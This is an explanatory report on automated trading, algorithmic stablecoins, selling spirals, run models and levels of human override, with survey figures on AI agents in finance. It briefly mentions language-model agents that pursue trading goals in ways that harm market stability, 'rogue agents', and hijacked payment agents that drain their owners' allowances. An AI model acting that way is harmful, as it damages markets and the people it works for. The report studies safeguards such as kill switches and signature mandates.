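# Autonomous AI agents in financial markets and algorithmic stablecoins: systemic risks and human override

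## How automated trading and algorithmic stablecoins work

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, currencies or crypto tokens according to rules or goals their owners set in advance. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, called its peg, which is usually one US dollar. An algorithmic stablecoin does not have full outside reserves and holds its peg mainly through code that changes the supply of coins or swaps them for a related token. Automated trading developed on stock and futures exchanges, while stablecoins developed on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep synchronized. In both settings, programs can keep selling as prices fall while people are unsure who has the power to stop them.

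### Order books, market makers and borrowed money

An order book lists all open offers to buy or sell an asset. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The bid is the highest price among the buy orders, the ask is the lowest price among the sell orders, and the spread is the gap between them. A trader who can wait posts a limit order, which specifies a price and joins the list. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which the exchange matches with the best offer on the other side, then the next best, until the order is complete.

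A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell an asset, earning the gap between the two prices. The market maker risks being left with inventory nobody wants and trading with people who know more about the asset's value. Both risks grow in a falling market, since most incoming orders are sales. A market maker can respond by lowering its prices, offering to buy less, or leaving the market.

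Here is a small invented order book for one share.

| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.90 | 1,000 |

Someone now sells 1,000 shares at once, filling bids for 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.97. The average price is about $9.98, less than two cents below the original best bid, but the best bid is now $9.90 and the spread has widened from two cents to twelve. This movement is called the sale's price impact. If market makers had cancelled half of the buy orders at every price beforehand, the same sale would have used up every bid, and the next seller would have found no buyer.

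Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues cite a 1985 definition by the economist Albert Kyle, who split liquidity into tightness (a small spread), depth (the size of order it takes to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). A snapshot of the order book doesn't measure resiliency. *Price fluctuations from the order book perspective* treats the impact calculated from a snapshot as "virtual", because real market makers would post new orders as soon as a large one arrived. The table above therefore probably overstates the damage on an ordinary day, but it understates the damage when market makers are leaving.

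Borrowing can force investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a trader puts up $100, borrows $400 and buys $500 of shares, which is leverage of five to one. The broker requires the trader's own money, called margin, to cover at least a fifth of the position. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $450 and the debt is $400, so the trader's remaining $50 covers only a ninth. The trader must then add $40 or sell $200 of shares, nearly half the holding. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) describes how leveraged firms with similar positions can each sell to protect themselves without taking account of how their combined sales affect the price.

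### Three kinds of trading program

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that people wrote. A complete one could be as short as "If the price falls 5% below yesterday's close, sell a tenth of the holding", though those in actual use run to many thousands of lines. People chose the strategy, and the program only checks whether its conditions are currently met. A supervisor with the code can work out in advance what the program will do.

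In reinforcement learning, people choose the reward (such as trading profit), the permitted actions and the data, and the program finds a strategy by trial and error. Nobody writes a rule for when to sell, and the trained program may not contain one that a person could read.

Much of what firms call AI trading falls between these two kinds. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes machine learning as already common in predicting returns and choosing portfolios. Rules and risk limits written by people usually turn these predictions into orders. The Bank of England found in 2025 that trading firms and hedge funds used techniques such as neural networks largely inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Some were experimenting with strategies that could operate with minimal human involvement. One obstacle was that many markets have too little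 good-quality data, and a neural network can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

A language-model agent decides what to trade by reasoning in text with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Aldasoro and colleagues write that such a model becomes an agent when it is given planning, long-term memory and access to tools, which may include running code, searching the internet and placing trades. Its owner can state a goal in ordinary words. The agent then makes many decisions that are fixed in advance in the other kinds of program, including which news to read, what analysis to run and whether to keep to the original plan. It may also pursue the goal in ways that harm things nobody thought to mention, such as market stability.

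Two worries about AI trading, herding and model monoculture, concern the behavior of many firms more than any single program. Herding means that many traders make the same trade at the same time. Model monoculture means that many firms rely on the same few AI models or data sources, which could cause herding even among firms that never communicate. Rule-based algorithms can also cause herding if enough firms adopt the same rule.

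### Three ways to hold a peg

*Stablecoins in 2025* (Carapella, Lubis and Vardoulakis, 2026) reports that stablecoins were worth a total of $317 billion on April 6, 2026. Tether and USD Coin, which both hold reserves, make up roughly 90% of that. Algorithmic stablecoins are now a small part of the market and matter to this report mostly because of how they failed.

A reserve-backed coin is the simplest design. A company issues a coin for each dollar it receives, keeps the dollar in bank deposits, US government debt or other assets, and promises to return it on demand. Its ability to keep that promise depends on its reserves, which differ between companies. Carapella and colleagues report that, according to the companies' own disclosures, Tether held about $1.04 of assets per coin but only about $0.74 in safer assets, while Circle, which issues USD Coin, held the full dollar in safer assets.

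A crypto-backed coin has collateral worth more than the coins issued. The standard example is Dai, which users create by borrowing. The Philadelphia Fed's *Stablecoins and the Future of the Dollar* gives the example of a user who locks up $150 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and receives 100 new Dai. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, holds the ether until the user repays. If the ether's value drops below the required ratio to the debt, the contract sells it to cover the loan, which is called a liquidation. Careful borrowers deposit more than the minimum, because at the minimum any fall in ether's price triggers a liquidation.

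An algorithmic stablecoin is usually paired with a backing token whose price floats. The contract will always swap one stablecoin for $1 worth of newly created backing token, and the reverse. The stablecoin needs no other backing. Watsky, Allen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Primary and Secondary Markets for Stablecoins* that the backing therefore comes from inside the same system as the coin, whereas ether, which helps back the stablecoin Dai, would have value even if Dai did not exist. TerraUSD, backed by LUNA, was the largest algorithmic stablecoin of this kind until both tokens collapsed in May 2022.

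All three designs rely on arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Suppose the coin has fallen to $0.98.

- With a reserve-backed coin, a trading firm buys a million coins for $980,000, returns them to the issuer and collects $1,000,000. Its buying lifts the price, and the issuer cancels the returned coins.
- With Dai, a borrower who owes 100 Dai can buy them for $98, clear a $100 debt and get the ether back.
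- With an algorithmic coin, a trader pays $0.98, swaps the coin for $1 of backing token and sells the token, keeping two cents.

The algorithmic version is weak at the final sale, because a trader loses money if the backing token falls more than 2% between the swap and the sale, and then has no reason to repeat the trade. The contract also creates more tokens per coin as the token's price falls, so each redemption leaves more tokens for others to buy. It creates a fiftieth of a token for each coin when the token trades at $50, and two tokens when it trades at 50 cents.

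Reserve-backed coins have a different limitation because few people can redeem them directly. Watsky and colleagues note that Circle deals only with approved customers, mostly businesses, and that Tether's reported minimum was $100,000. Everyone else has to sell on an exchange at the market price. Letting in more arbitrageurs would hold the price closer to $1, but Ma, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue that it can also make a run more likely, in which holders rush to redeem or sell because they expect others to do so. The trades that pull the price back also force the issuer to sell reserves, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of their research. An issuer whose assets are hard to sell quickly may be safer with a looser peg.

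Fixed code and the staff of the companies that hold reserves have so far run stablecoin pegs, not AI. The "algorithm" in an algorithmic stablecoin is a swap formula or a supply rule. Wells (2025), in *Stablecoins and Financial Stability*, describes such coins as relying on automated adjustments. The mechanism does not learn or assess whether it should keep operating. People can vote to change the settings of some systems, as holders of a companion token have done for Dai, but the contract then applies the new settings just as mechanically.

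### Trading pools, price oracles and liquidation bots

Much blockchain trading does without an order book. An automated market maker is a smart contract that holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price between them by formula. The best-known formula came from an article by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the exchange Uniswap put it to use in 2018, as *From x\*y=k to Uniswap Hooks* (2024) recounts. If the pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, each trade must leave their product unchanged:

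*x* · *y* = *k*

This is the constant-product rule. A trader who deposits an amount Δ*x* of the first token receives

Δ*y* = *y* · Δ*x* / (*x* + Δ*x*)

of the second, and the price of the second token, counted in the first, is *x*/*y*.

Maymin (2026), in *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens*, gives the example of a pool of 1,000 TAO and 40,000 ALPHA, two tokens from a blockchain network called Bittensor. The starting price of ALPHA is 0.025 TAO. A trader deposits 100 TAO and receives 3,636.4 ALPHA, which leaves 1,100 TAO and 36,363.6 ALPHA in the pool. Depositing 10% of the TAO reserve raises the price by 21%, to about 0.030 TAO, because the price rises with the square of that reserve (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). If the pool held ten times as much of each token, the same deposit would raise the price by about 2%. Selling 4,000 ALPHA into the original pool would cut the price by 17%. Trading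 fees would alter these figures slightly.

Unlike a market maker, the pool does not cancel its bids when prices fall. A seller always gets something, though at a worse and worse rate, unless the people who supplied the pool's tokens withdraw them. For tokens that trade nowhere else, a sale of a given value moves the price by a larger percentage as the price drops, because the pool holds less of the currency that sellers want. Maymin derives from this that the variance of returns should be inversely proportional to the price, an elasticity of −1. In real trading of 90 Bittensor tokens, the median elasticity was −0.86, close to the predicted value.

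Smart contracts cannot look up outside prices themselves, so those that need them use a price oracle, a service that supplies them. A Uniswap pool can serve as an oracle because arbitrageurs trade against it whenever its price drifts from the price elsewhere, pushing its price back. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) concludes that such pools track the outside price closely if the outside market is liquid enough. The outside market is most likely to lack that liquidity in a crash, when lending contracts most need a correct price.

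A contract like Dai's runs only when someone calls it, so it pays a reward to whoever reports a loan with too little collateral. Liquidation bots, usually simple rule-based algorithms, check loans against the oracle's price and race for the reward. Suppose a borrower has put up $180 of ether for a loan of 100 Dai, which requires at least $150 of collateral. If ether's price falls by a fifth, the collateral is worth only $144, so a bot calls the contract, which sells ether. The sale can push the price down further and bring the next loan below its minimum, a sequence that the Philadelphia Fed calls a "liquidation spiral".

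### Selling into a fall, and who can stop it

Margin calls, liquidations and swaps against a backing token are all commitments to sell when prices are already falling, and programs carry them out whether or not there are buyers. None of this requires AI. Aldasoro and colleagues trace much of the US stock market crash of October 1987 to portfolio insurance, a strategy in which rule-based programs sold shares once prices fell below a set level. Many institutions used it, and each round of sales set off more. Automated selling also played a part in the 2010 Flash Crash. Evidence about fixed rules cannot show whether learning algorithms or language-model agents would make such episodes worse.

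Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and impairs the financial system as a whole. It can exist even when each firm is well managed, as in the margin example above, where the broker and the trader who sells both act prudently. The size of the risk from stablecoins is disputed. Carapella and colleagues think it grows as coins become tied to banks, card networks and brokers. At a conference session recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *Stablecoin and Financial Stability* (2026), Scott Bauguess of the crypto exchange Coinbase said there was no systemic risk, but conceded that this was a controversial view from someone at a crypto company. Coinbase also shares revenue with Circle, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. The links to banks, card networks and brokers mostly involve reserve-backed coins.

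Human override means any decision by a person or authority that stops, limits or reverses a running automated system. It can happen at four levels.

| Level | Who can act | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Traders, risk managers | Use a kill switch, which cancels the system's orders and stops it from sending more |
| Exchange | The exchange's operator | Halt one share or contract, or cut off a member firm |
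| Whole market | Exchanges and regulators together | Halt trading in all shares |
| Protocol | Keyholders, a council or voters | Pause a blockchain program, freeze a coin or halt the chain |

Exchanges and whole markets also have circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit trading when prices move past a set threshold. They only partly fit the definition of human override, because people choose the threshold, perhaps years in advance, and the halt is then automatic.

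Blockchain systems differ in who can intervene and how. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies interventions by how much they stop and who can trigger them. The broadest stop a whole network, as when BNB Chain halted in October 2022 during a $570 million theft. Narrower ones freeze a single asset, pause one application (a protocol pause), disable one feature of an application, or block particular accounts. An intervention may be triggered by a few people with cryptographic keys, an appointed council, or a vote. Keyholders can act quickly, but users have to trust them not to abuse their power. A vote has a stronger claim to legitimacy but may come too late.

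Some systems have no such switch. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes. Without a built-in control, the remaining option is to persuade the people who run the network's computers to adopt altered software. Ethereum's community did that in 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO.

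## How far AI agents already trade

Many financial firms now use AI agents, but few let them place trades without a person's approval. Some individual investors have opened brokerage accounts in which an agent does the trading. Agents have also begun to pay for online services with stablecoins. Surveys cover the firms reasonably well, but most figures on retail accounts and stablecoin payments come from the companies that provide those services.

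### What British firms reported in 2026

The most detailed figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series. According to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), participation was voluntary and firms had until July 31 to respond. The results came out on October 26. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents.

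| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have agents at several levels. The 2% share is only about two of the 105 firms. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 7%. The sample was not random, and firms that are keen on AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

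The table covers agents of every sort, and the most common ones write code or help with office work. DIGIT reports that at most 9% of firms, or about nine, had agents for sensitive tasks or planned to have them within 12 months. These tasks include placing trades, making payments and approving decisions about customers. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution as limited.

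These figures count firms, not trades or money. The sample includes insurers and other firms that may do little trading, which lowers the percentage. The survey would also count a large market maker with a trading agent only once, even if it mattered more to the market than the other eight firms combined.

The 2024 survey also reported 2%, but as the share of AI *use cases* with fully autonomous decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). A single firm can have dozens of use cases, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed. The share of firms using any AI is easier to follow over time. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put it at 75%, up from 58% in 2022, and by 2026 it was 86%, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between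 rounds.

Both regulators expect agents to do more. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for systemic risk, warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures as its use expands in payments, trading and investment services. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. Its summary links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks and does not attribute any of the year's market volatility to trading by agents.

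### Professional traders and the algorithms they already use

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest trading firms, do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Such a policy still allows AI to forecast prices or suggest trades, and rule-based algorithms to send the orders.

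*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders doubt agents will replace them soon. They point to the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this. The argument about relationships is also stronger for rarely traded bonds, where selling a large block may require negotiating with a dealer, than for popular shares, which a program can sell on an exchange without talking to anyone.

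Estimates usually put algorithms' share of stock trading at more than half, but most of this trading is much simpler than AI, so the figure doesn't show how far AI has taken over, although people often quote it that way. For example, a pension fund manager may decide to buy 100,000 shares and use a rule-based algorithm to split the purchase into 1,000 orders of 100, which reduces the price impact. All 1,000 orders count as algorithmic trading, although a person chose the share, the amount and whether to buy or sell. A market maker's program that updates its prices by a fixed formula also counts.

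The figure also depends on how trades are counted, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If algorithms placed half of all orders and the orders met at random, an algorithm would be on at least one side of three quarters of trades. An analyst could correctly report either 50% or 75% for the same market. Readers could not tell from either number how many of the algorithms learn, or whether any can choose a new strategy.

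### Why other surveys give different numbers

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI. Of all firms surveyed, 29% were only running pilots, and 23% placed themselves in one of two more advanced stages, "scaling" and "transforming". The 23% is the fairest figure to compare with the 80% of British firms that had deployed agents, so the gap between the two surveys is wider than the 52% figure suggests.

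Timing explains some of the gap. The Cambridge survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026, at least half a year before the British survey closed. The Cambridge survey also covered a different population. Of its 352 firms around the world, 203 were fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) and 129 had fewer than 50 employees. Smaller firms reported less use of agents than larger ones, at 47% against 57%.

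The definitions differ too. In the Cambridge survey, an agentic system receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, chooses tools and revises its approach as results come in. Firms in the British survey could count an agent that only supports a human decision. A tool that summarizes research for a fund manager might count as agentic only in the British survey.

Estimates from other surveys also vary. The Cambridge report cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production. In June 2026, the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive.

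| Reported by | What the survey counted | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Agents deployed, UK | 80% |
| DIGIT | Agents with broad autonomy, UK | 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Agentic AI in pilots or beyond, worldwide | 52% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Agentic AI beyond pilots, worldwide | 23% |
| CIO Dive | Agents deployed | 62% |
| CIO Dive | Agents with autonomy (93% of the 62%) | 58% |

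The gap between 2% and 58% is too large to come from sampling alone, so "autonomy" probably means different things in the two surveys. An agent that acts within predefined rules has some autonomy in the ordinary sense, and 46% of the British firms had one.

None of these percentages measures trading. The closest is the Cambridge survey's category "trading and portfolio intelligence", in which 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions were piloting or using AI. The category includes AI of any kind, even programs that analyze a portfolio but never send an order.

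### Shared suppliers

Firms that keep people in charge of trades may still depend on the same outside technology. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the third-party systems they used, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

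These numbers are good evidence that a supplier's outage or faulty update could hit many firms at once. They are weaker evidence of model monoculture, because two banks can rent computers from the same company and run different trading models on them.

In the Cambridge survey, OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the financial firms, Google to 57% and Anthropic to 35%, with many firms using more than one supplier. Most of this use was probably outside trading, since the most common applications were process automation, data visualization and software engineering. Two firms can also give the same model different data and instructions, and experiments would be needed to tell whether their agents would still trade alike.

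The British firms ranked the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern from widespread AI, ahead of herding. DIGIT reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm without ongoing monitoring may be slow to notice that it needs to use its kill switch.

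### Retail accounts and live contests

Individual investors can hand trading decisions to AI agents without a risk committee's approval. The American brokerage Robinhood presented agentic trading as one of 17 new products on its October 2026 earnings call, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) states that Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September.

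The number of accounts is a poor measure of the amount of trading. Some accounts may be empty, some owners may check every order, and others may have tried the feature only once. Robinhood's paid membership plan has five million subscribers, and the number of agentic accounts is about 3% of that.

Even a small total could matter in a thinly traded stock. Suppose 1% of the 150,000 accounts each sell $2,000 of the same stock within a few minutes, for a combined $3 million. That could overwhelm the buyers of a stock that normally trades $500,000 a day, though it would barely affect one that trades billions of dollars a day. Possible herding of this kind led Democrats on a congressional committee to send questions to the US securities regulator in June 2026.

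Besides Robinhood, Wang and Saxena list RockAlpha and Composer as services whose agents manage real money, and Nof1 as one that serves retail users. They note that the most widely used academic design for a trading agent has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Stars work much like bookmarks, so they don't measure how many people trade with the design. None of the seven published code releases they examined included the code needed to send an order, so a user would have to add it.

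Nof1 is also known for live contests in which language models trade real money. The advantage over a test on historical prices is that the agent pays real trading costs and cannot have read about the outcome in its training data. But a model can win by luck. If six models with no skill trade for one month, using strategies with a volatility of 60% a year, the standard deviation of each model's monthly return is 60% / √12, or about 17%. If their results are independent and normally distributed, the best of the six will gain about 22% on average, so a 20% profit for the winner would not be unusual.

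Running the contest for longer helps only slowly. If a strategy earns an average of *μ* a year more than a simple benchmark, with volatility *σ*, then after *T* years the average gain divided by its standard error is expected to be

*μ* · √*T* / *σ*

Statisticians usually want this ratio to be about 2 before they rule out luck. With an excess return of 20% a year and a volatility of 60%, reaching 2 takes 36 years. Contests are more useful for studying how agents behave, such as how much they borrow, how often they trade and whether they keep to their limits, because each agent makes many such choices in a few weeks. Contests cannot show what would happen to prices if thousands of agents behaved the same way, unless the contestants trade enough to move the market.

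### Agents that spend stablecoins

An agent with a crypto wallet can hold stablecoins and pay other programs at any hour, without a bank account. Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* describes a payment system called x402, named after a long-standing web code that means "payment required". When a program asks a website for data or a service, the website replies with this code, and the program sends its request again with a payment attached.

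By its own figures, the network had processed more than 35 million transactions by January 2026, worth about $10 million in total, or about 29 cents each on average. The total equals roughly 0.003% of the value of all stablecoins in April 2026. Ordinary software can also use x402, so the count does not show how many of these payments an AI agent decided to make.

The main danger at this scale is theft from the agent's owner. Some simple versions of the system give a payment service standing permission to withdraw money, and an attacker could exploit that permission. Attackers can also exploit the add-ons that give agents new abilities. Airre and Lijour cite an analysis of 31,132 such add-ons in which 26% had at least one security weakness.

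The proposed remedy is to let the agent suggest payments but never send them. A separate program with fixed rules checks each suggestion against a mandate, which sets the permitted recipients, purpose, maximum amount and expiry date. Small payments come from an allowance the owner funds in advance. Any payment that exceeds the mandate needs a signature that the automated parts cannot produce alone. If there are two automated parts, each holds one share of the signing key and a valid signature requires three, so a person has to take part. This gives the owner a form of human override over large payments, but a hijacked agent can still waste the allowance.

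The design does not protect the owner if the stablecoin loses its peg. Airre and Lijour treat this as a risk that agents share, because a fall in the coin that reduces the value of one payment will probably reduce the value of others in the same coin. Agents instructed to protect their owners' money might then all try to sell the coin at once. Their payments total $10 million, spread over millions of transactions, so they would add very little to a run today.

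## Theory of selling spirals and stablecoin runs

Runs and selling spirals are two theoretical explanations for why a moderate loss can become a crash. In a selling spiral, falling prices force sales that push prices down further. AI could change how quickly runs and spirals unfold and how many traders join in.

### How a fall feeds on itself

The size of a selling spiral depends on two numbers. Let *k* be the value of the sales that each 1% fall in price triggers, through margin calls or automatic selling rules. Let *λ* be the price impact, measured as the percentage by which each $1 billion of sales lowers the price. An initial fall of *s* triggers sales of *ks*, which lower the price by a further *λks*. That fall triggers another of (*λk*)²*s*, and so on. If *λk* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the rounds add up to

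total fall = *s* / (1 − *λk*)

If *λk* is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the total has no finite limit.

Suppose bad news lowers the price by 1%, each 1% fall triggers $1 billion of forced sales, and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. Then *λk* is 0.5 and the price falls 2% in total, half from the news and half from forced sales. If market makers withdraw half their depth, the same sale moves the price twice as far. This raises *λk* to 1, and each round of forced sales lowers the price by another 1%, even though the news and the forced sellers are the same as before.

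| Depth withdrawn by market makers | Price impact of $1 billion | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.63% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 0.83% | 6.0% |
| 45% | 0.91% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 1.00% | No finite limit |

Losing the first fifth of the depth adds less than one percentage point to the fall, while increasing the loss of depth from 40% to 45% adds five points. A market can therefore look sound until shortly before it fails. In practice the price stops falling when forced sellers run out of things to sell or buyers decide the asset is cheap. The formula also treats *k* and *λ* as constants, which is only reasonable for fairly small falls.

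For traders who borrow, *k* follows from their leverage. A trader who must keep leverage at *L* has to sell about (*L* − 1)% of the holding for each 1% fall. At five to one, as in the earlier margin example, traders with $25 billion of holdings would sell the $1 billion per 1% fall assumed above. At two to one, they would need $100 billion of holdings to sell that much.

The formula does not include time, so the rounds add up to the same total whether they take weeks or milliseconds. Speed still matters because outside buyers need time to notice a low price and find the money to buy. If all the rounds happen before those buyers arrive, the price impact stays high throughout.

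Past prices are a poor guide to this danger. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, who have written several of the main theoretical papers on AI and financial crises, distinguish exogenous from endogenous risk. Analysts can estimate exogenous risk from historical prices, while endogenous risk comes from traders reacting to one another. They write that quantitative hedge funds suffered sudden losses in 2007 because, as in the 1987 crash, the designers of selling programs had not allowed for many others doing the same. A fund can calculate its own contribution to *k*, but it usually cannot see the total.

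### Running because others run

Investors who aren't forced to sell may still do so because of what they expect others to do. In a bank run, depositors who arrive late bear the losses, so everyone wants to withdraw first. The Richmond Fed's *Why Stablecoins Fail* describes a similar logic in attacks on currency pegs. Speculators borrow the pegged currency and sell it, which breaks the peg only if enough of them join in. If the peg breaks, they repay the loan with cheaper currency, and if it holds, they lose only the cost of borrowing.

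*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts a model of currency attacks by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each investor decides whether to run or stay. Staying costs *c* and, if there is no crisis, brings in a larger amount, *g*. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches *θ*, which measures the strength of the system. If *θ* is 0.4, for example, the system survives if fewer than 40% run.

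| Investor's choice | Payoff in a crisis | Payoff without a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −*c* | *g* − *c* |

Suppose everyone knows *θ*, and it lies between 0 and 1. If investors expect the others to stay, they stay too and all make a profit. If they expect the others to run, they run and cause the crisis they feared. Both outcomes are possible at the same *θ*, so the strength of the system does not determine which one occurs.

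Private information can settle whether investors run. Suppose each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* that nobody else sees. Investors with very low estimates run whatever the others do, because they expect the system to fail anyway. Those with slightly higher estimates know that such investors may exist, so they run too, and the same reasoning extends to still higher estimates. Similarly, investors with very high estimates stay whatever the others do, which leads those with slightly lower estimates to stay too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, below which investors run and above which they stay.

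An investor exactly at the threshold does not know how their estimate ranks among the others, and so treats every share of runners from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability of avoiding a crisis is then *θ*, and the expected payoff from staying is *θg* − *c*. The investor is indifferent when this equals zero, which gives

*θ*\* = *c* / *g*

If staying costs 3 and brings in 10, the system fails when its strength is below 0.3 and survives when it is above.

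More accurate private estimates do not move this threshold. They reduce needless runs on a sound system but make runs on a weak one more complete. A public signal, such as a widely watched price or an official announcement, can also serve as a cue, because everyone who sees it knows that the others have seen it too. If the public signal is accurate enough relative to the private estimates, several outcomes become possible again, and investors may run only because they all expect a run.

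### Why 160% cover may not be enough

An algorithmic stablecoin is especially exposed to runs because its backing token loses value as holders cash out. The simplified model below isolates this effect and does not describe any particular coin.

Let *D* be the number of stablecoins outstanding, each pegged to $1, and let the backing tokens be worth *a* + *bD* in total. The first part, *a*, is what the tokens would be worth if the stablecoin did not exist, perhaps because they earn transaction fees on the blockchain. The second part, *bD*, comes from the stablecoin's popularity, with each coin in use adding *b* dollars. Investors who expect the coin to grow may push *b* above 1. The Richmond Fed compares the growth of TerraUSD to a company issuing short-term debt to buy back its own shares, because people created each new coin by destroying a dollar's worth of LUNA.

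When holders redeem *q* coins, the contract gives them newly created tokens that are supposed to be worth *q* dollars. Only *D* − *q* coins are left, however, so all the tokens together are now worth *a* + *b*(*D* − *q*). The new tokens cannot be worth more than this total. Redemption at par, meaning for a full dollar per coin, is therefore possible only if

*q* ≤ *a* + *b*(*D* − *q*)

or, after rearranging,

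*q* ≤ (*a* + *bD*) / (1 + *b*)

In a full run, *q* equals *D*, so the first condition becomes *D* ≤ *a*. The popularity term drops out because a coin that no one holds adds nothing to the token's value.

Suppose there are $10 billion of coins, *a* is $4 billion and *b* is 1.2. The tokens are worth $16 billion, so the coin appears to have 160% cover. Each $1 billion of redemptions costs the original token holders $2.2 billion. Of this, $1 billion goes to the people redeeming, and $1.2 billion disappears because fewer coins are in use.

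| Coins redeemed ($bn) | Value of all tokens ($bn) | Redeemers' tokens ($bn) | Original tokens ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |

The token's price reaches zero after about $7.3 billion of redemptions, and the holders of the remaining $2.7 billion get nothing. Anyone who understands this has a reason to be among the first 73% to redeem.

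The calculation values all the new tokens at the final price, as if everyone redeemed at once or buyers foresaw the whole run. Redemptions might instead come one after another, with each redeemer selling to buyers who think the run is over. In that case, holders could redeem all $10 billion at par while the token's price fell 92%. The buyers would have paid $10 billion for tokens that ended up worth about $2.7 billion, so the loss would fall on them instead of the redeemers.

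Comparing the total value of the tokens with the number of coins is therefore a poor test of safety. The Richmond Fed dates the decisive moment in TerraUSD's collapse to when LUNA's total value fell below that of the coins. In the simplified model, a full run could break the peg as soon as *D* exceeded *a*, which may happen much earlier. Nobody can observe *a* directly, because the market price reflects only the sum of the two parts.

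Published models reach similar conclusions by other routes. *Can Stablecoins be Stable?* (d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer, 2022) found that a purely algorithmic coin always has a possible outcome in which its price is zero, even if the issuer is fully committed to its policy. This resembles the simplified model with *a* equal to zero, where the token is worthless if nobody wants the coin. The version published in 2026 concludes that algorithmic backing can make economic sense but is more fragile than collateral. It also finds that an issuer's promise to buy back coins when demand drops is not credible even with full collateral. Smart contracts that nobody can alter help by binding the issuer. *Rational Ponzi Games in Algorithmic Stablecoin* (2022) applies the economic theory of Ponzi schemes to coins such as TerraUSD.

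*What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (Pongmala, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares several stablecoin designs in one model. Holders sell, redeem or keep their coins, depending on which they expect to pay most.

| Design | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| Full dollar reserves | The peg holds in all conditions |
| Partial dollar reserves | The peg may hold or break, depending on what holders expect |
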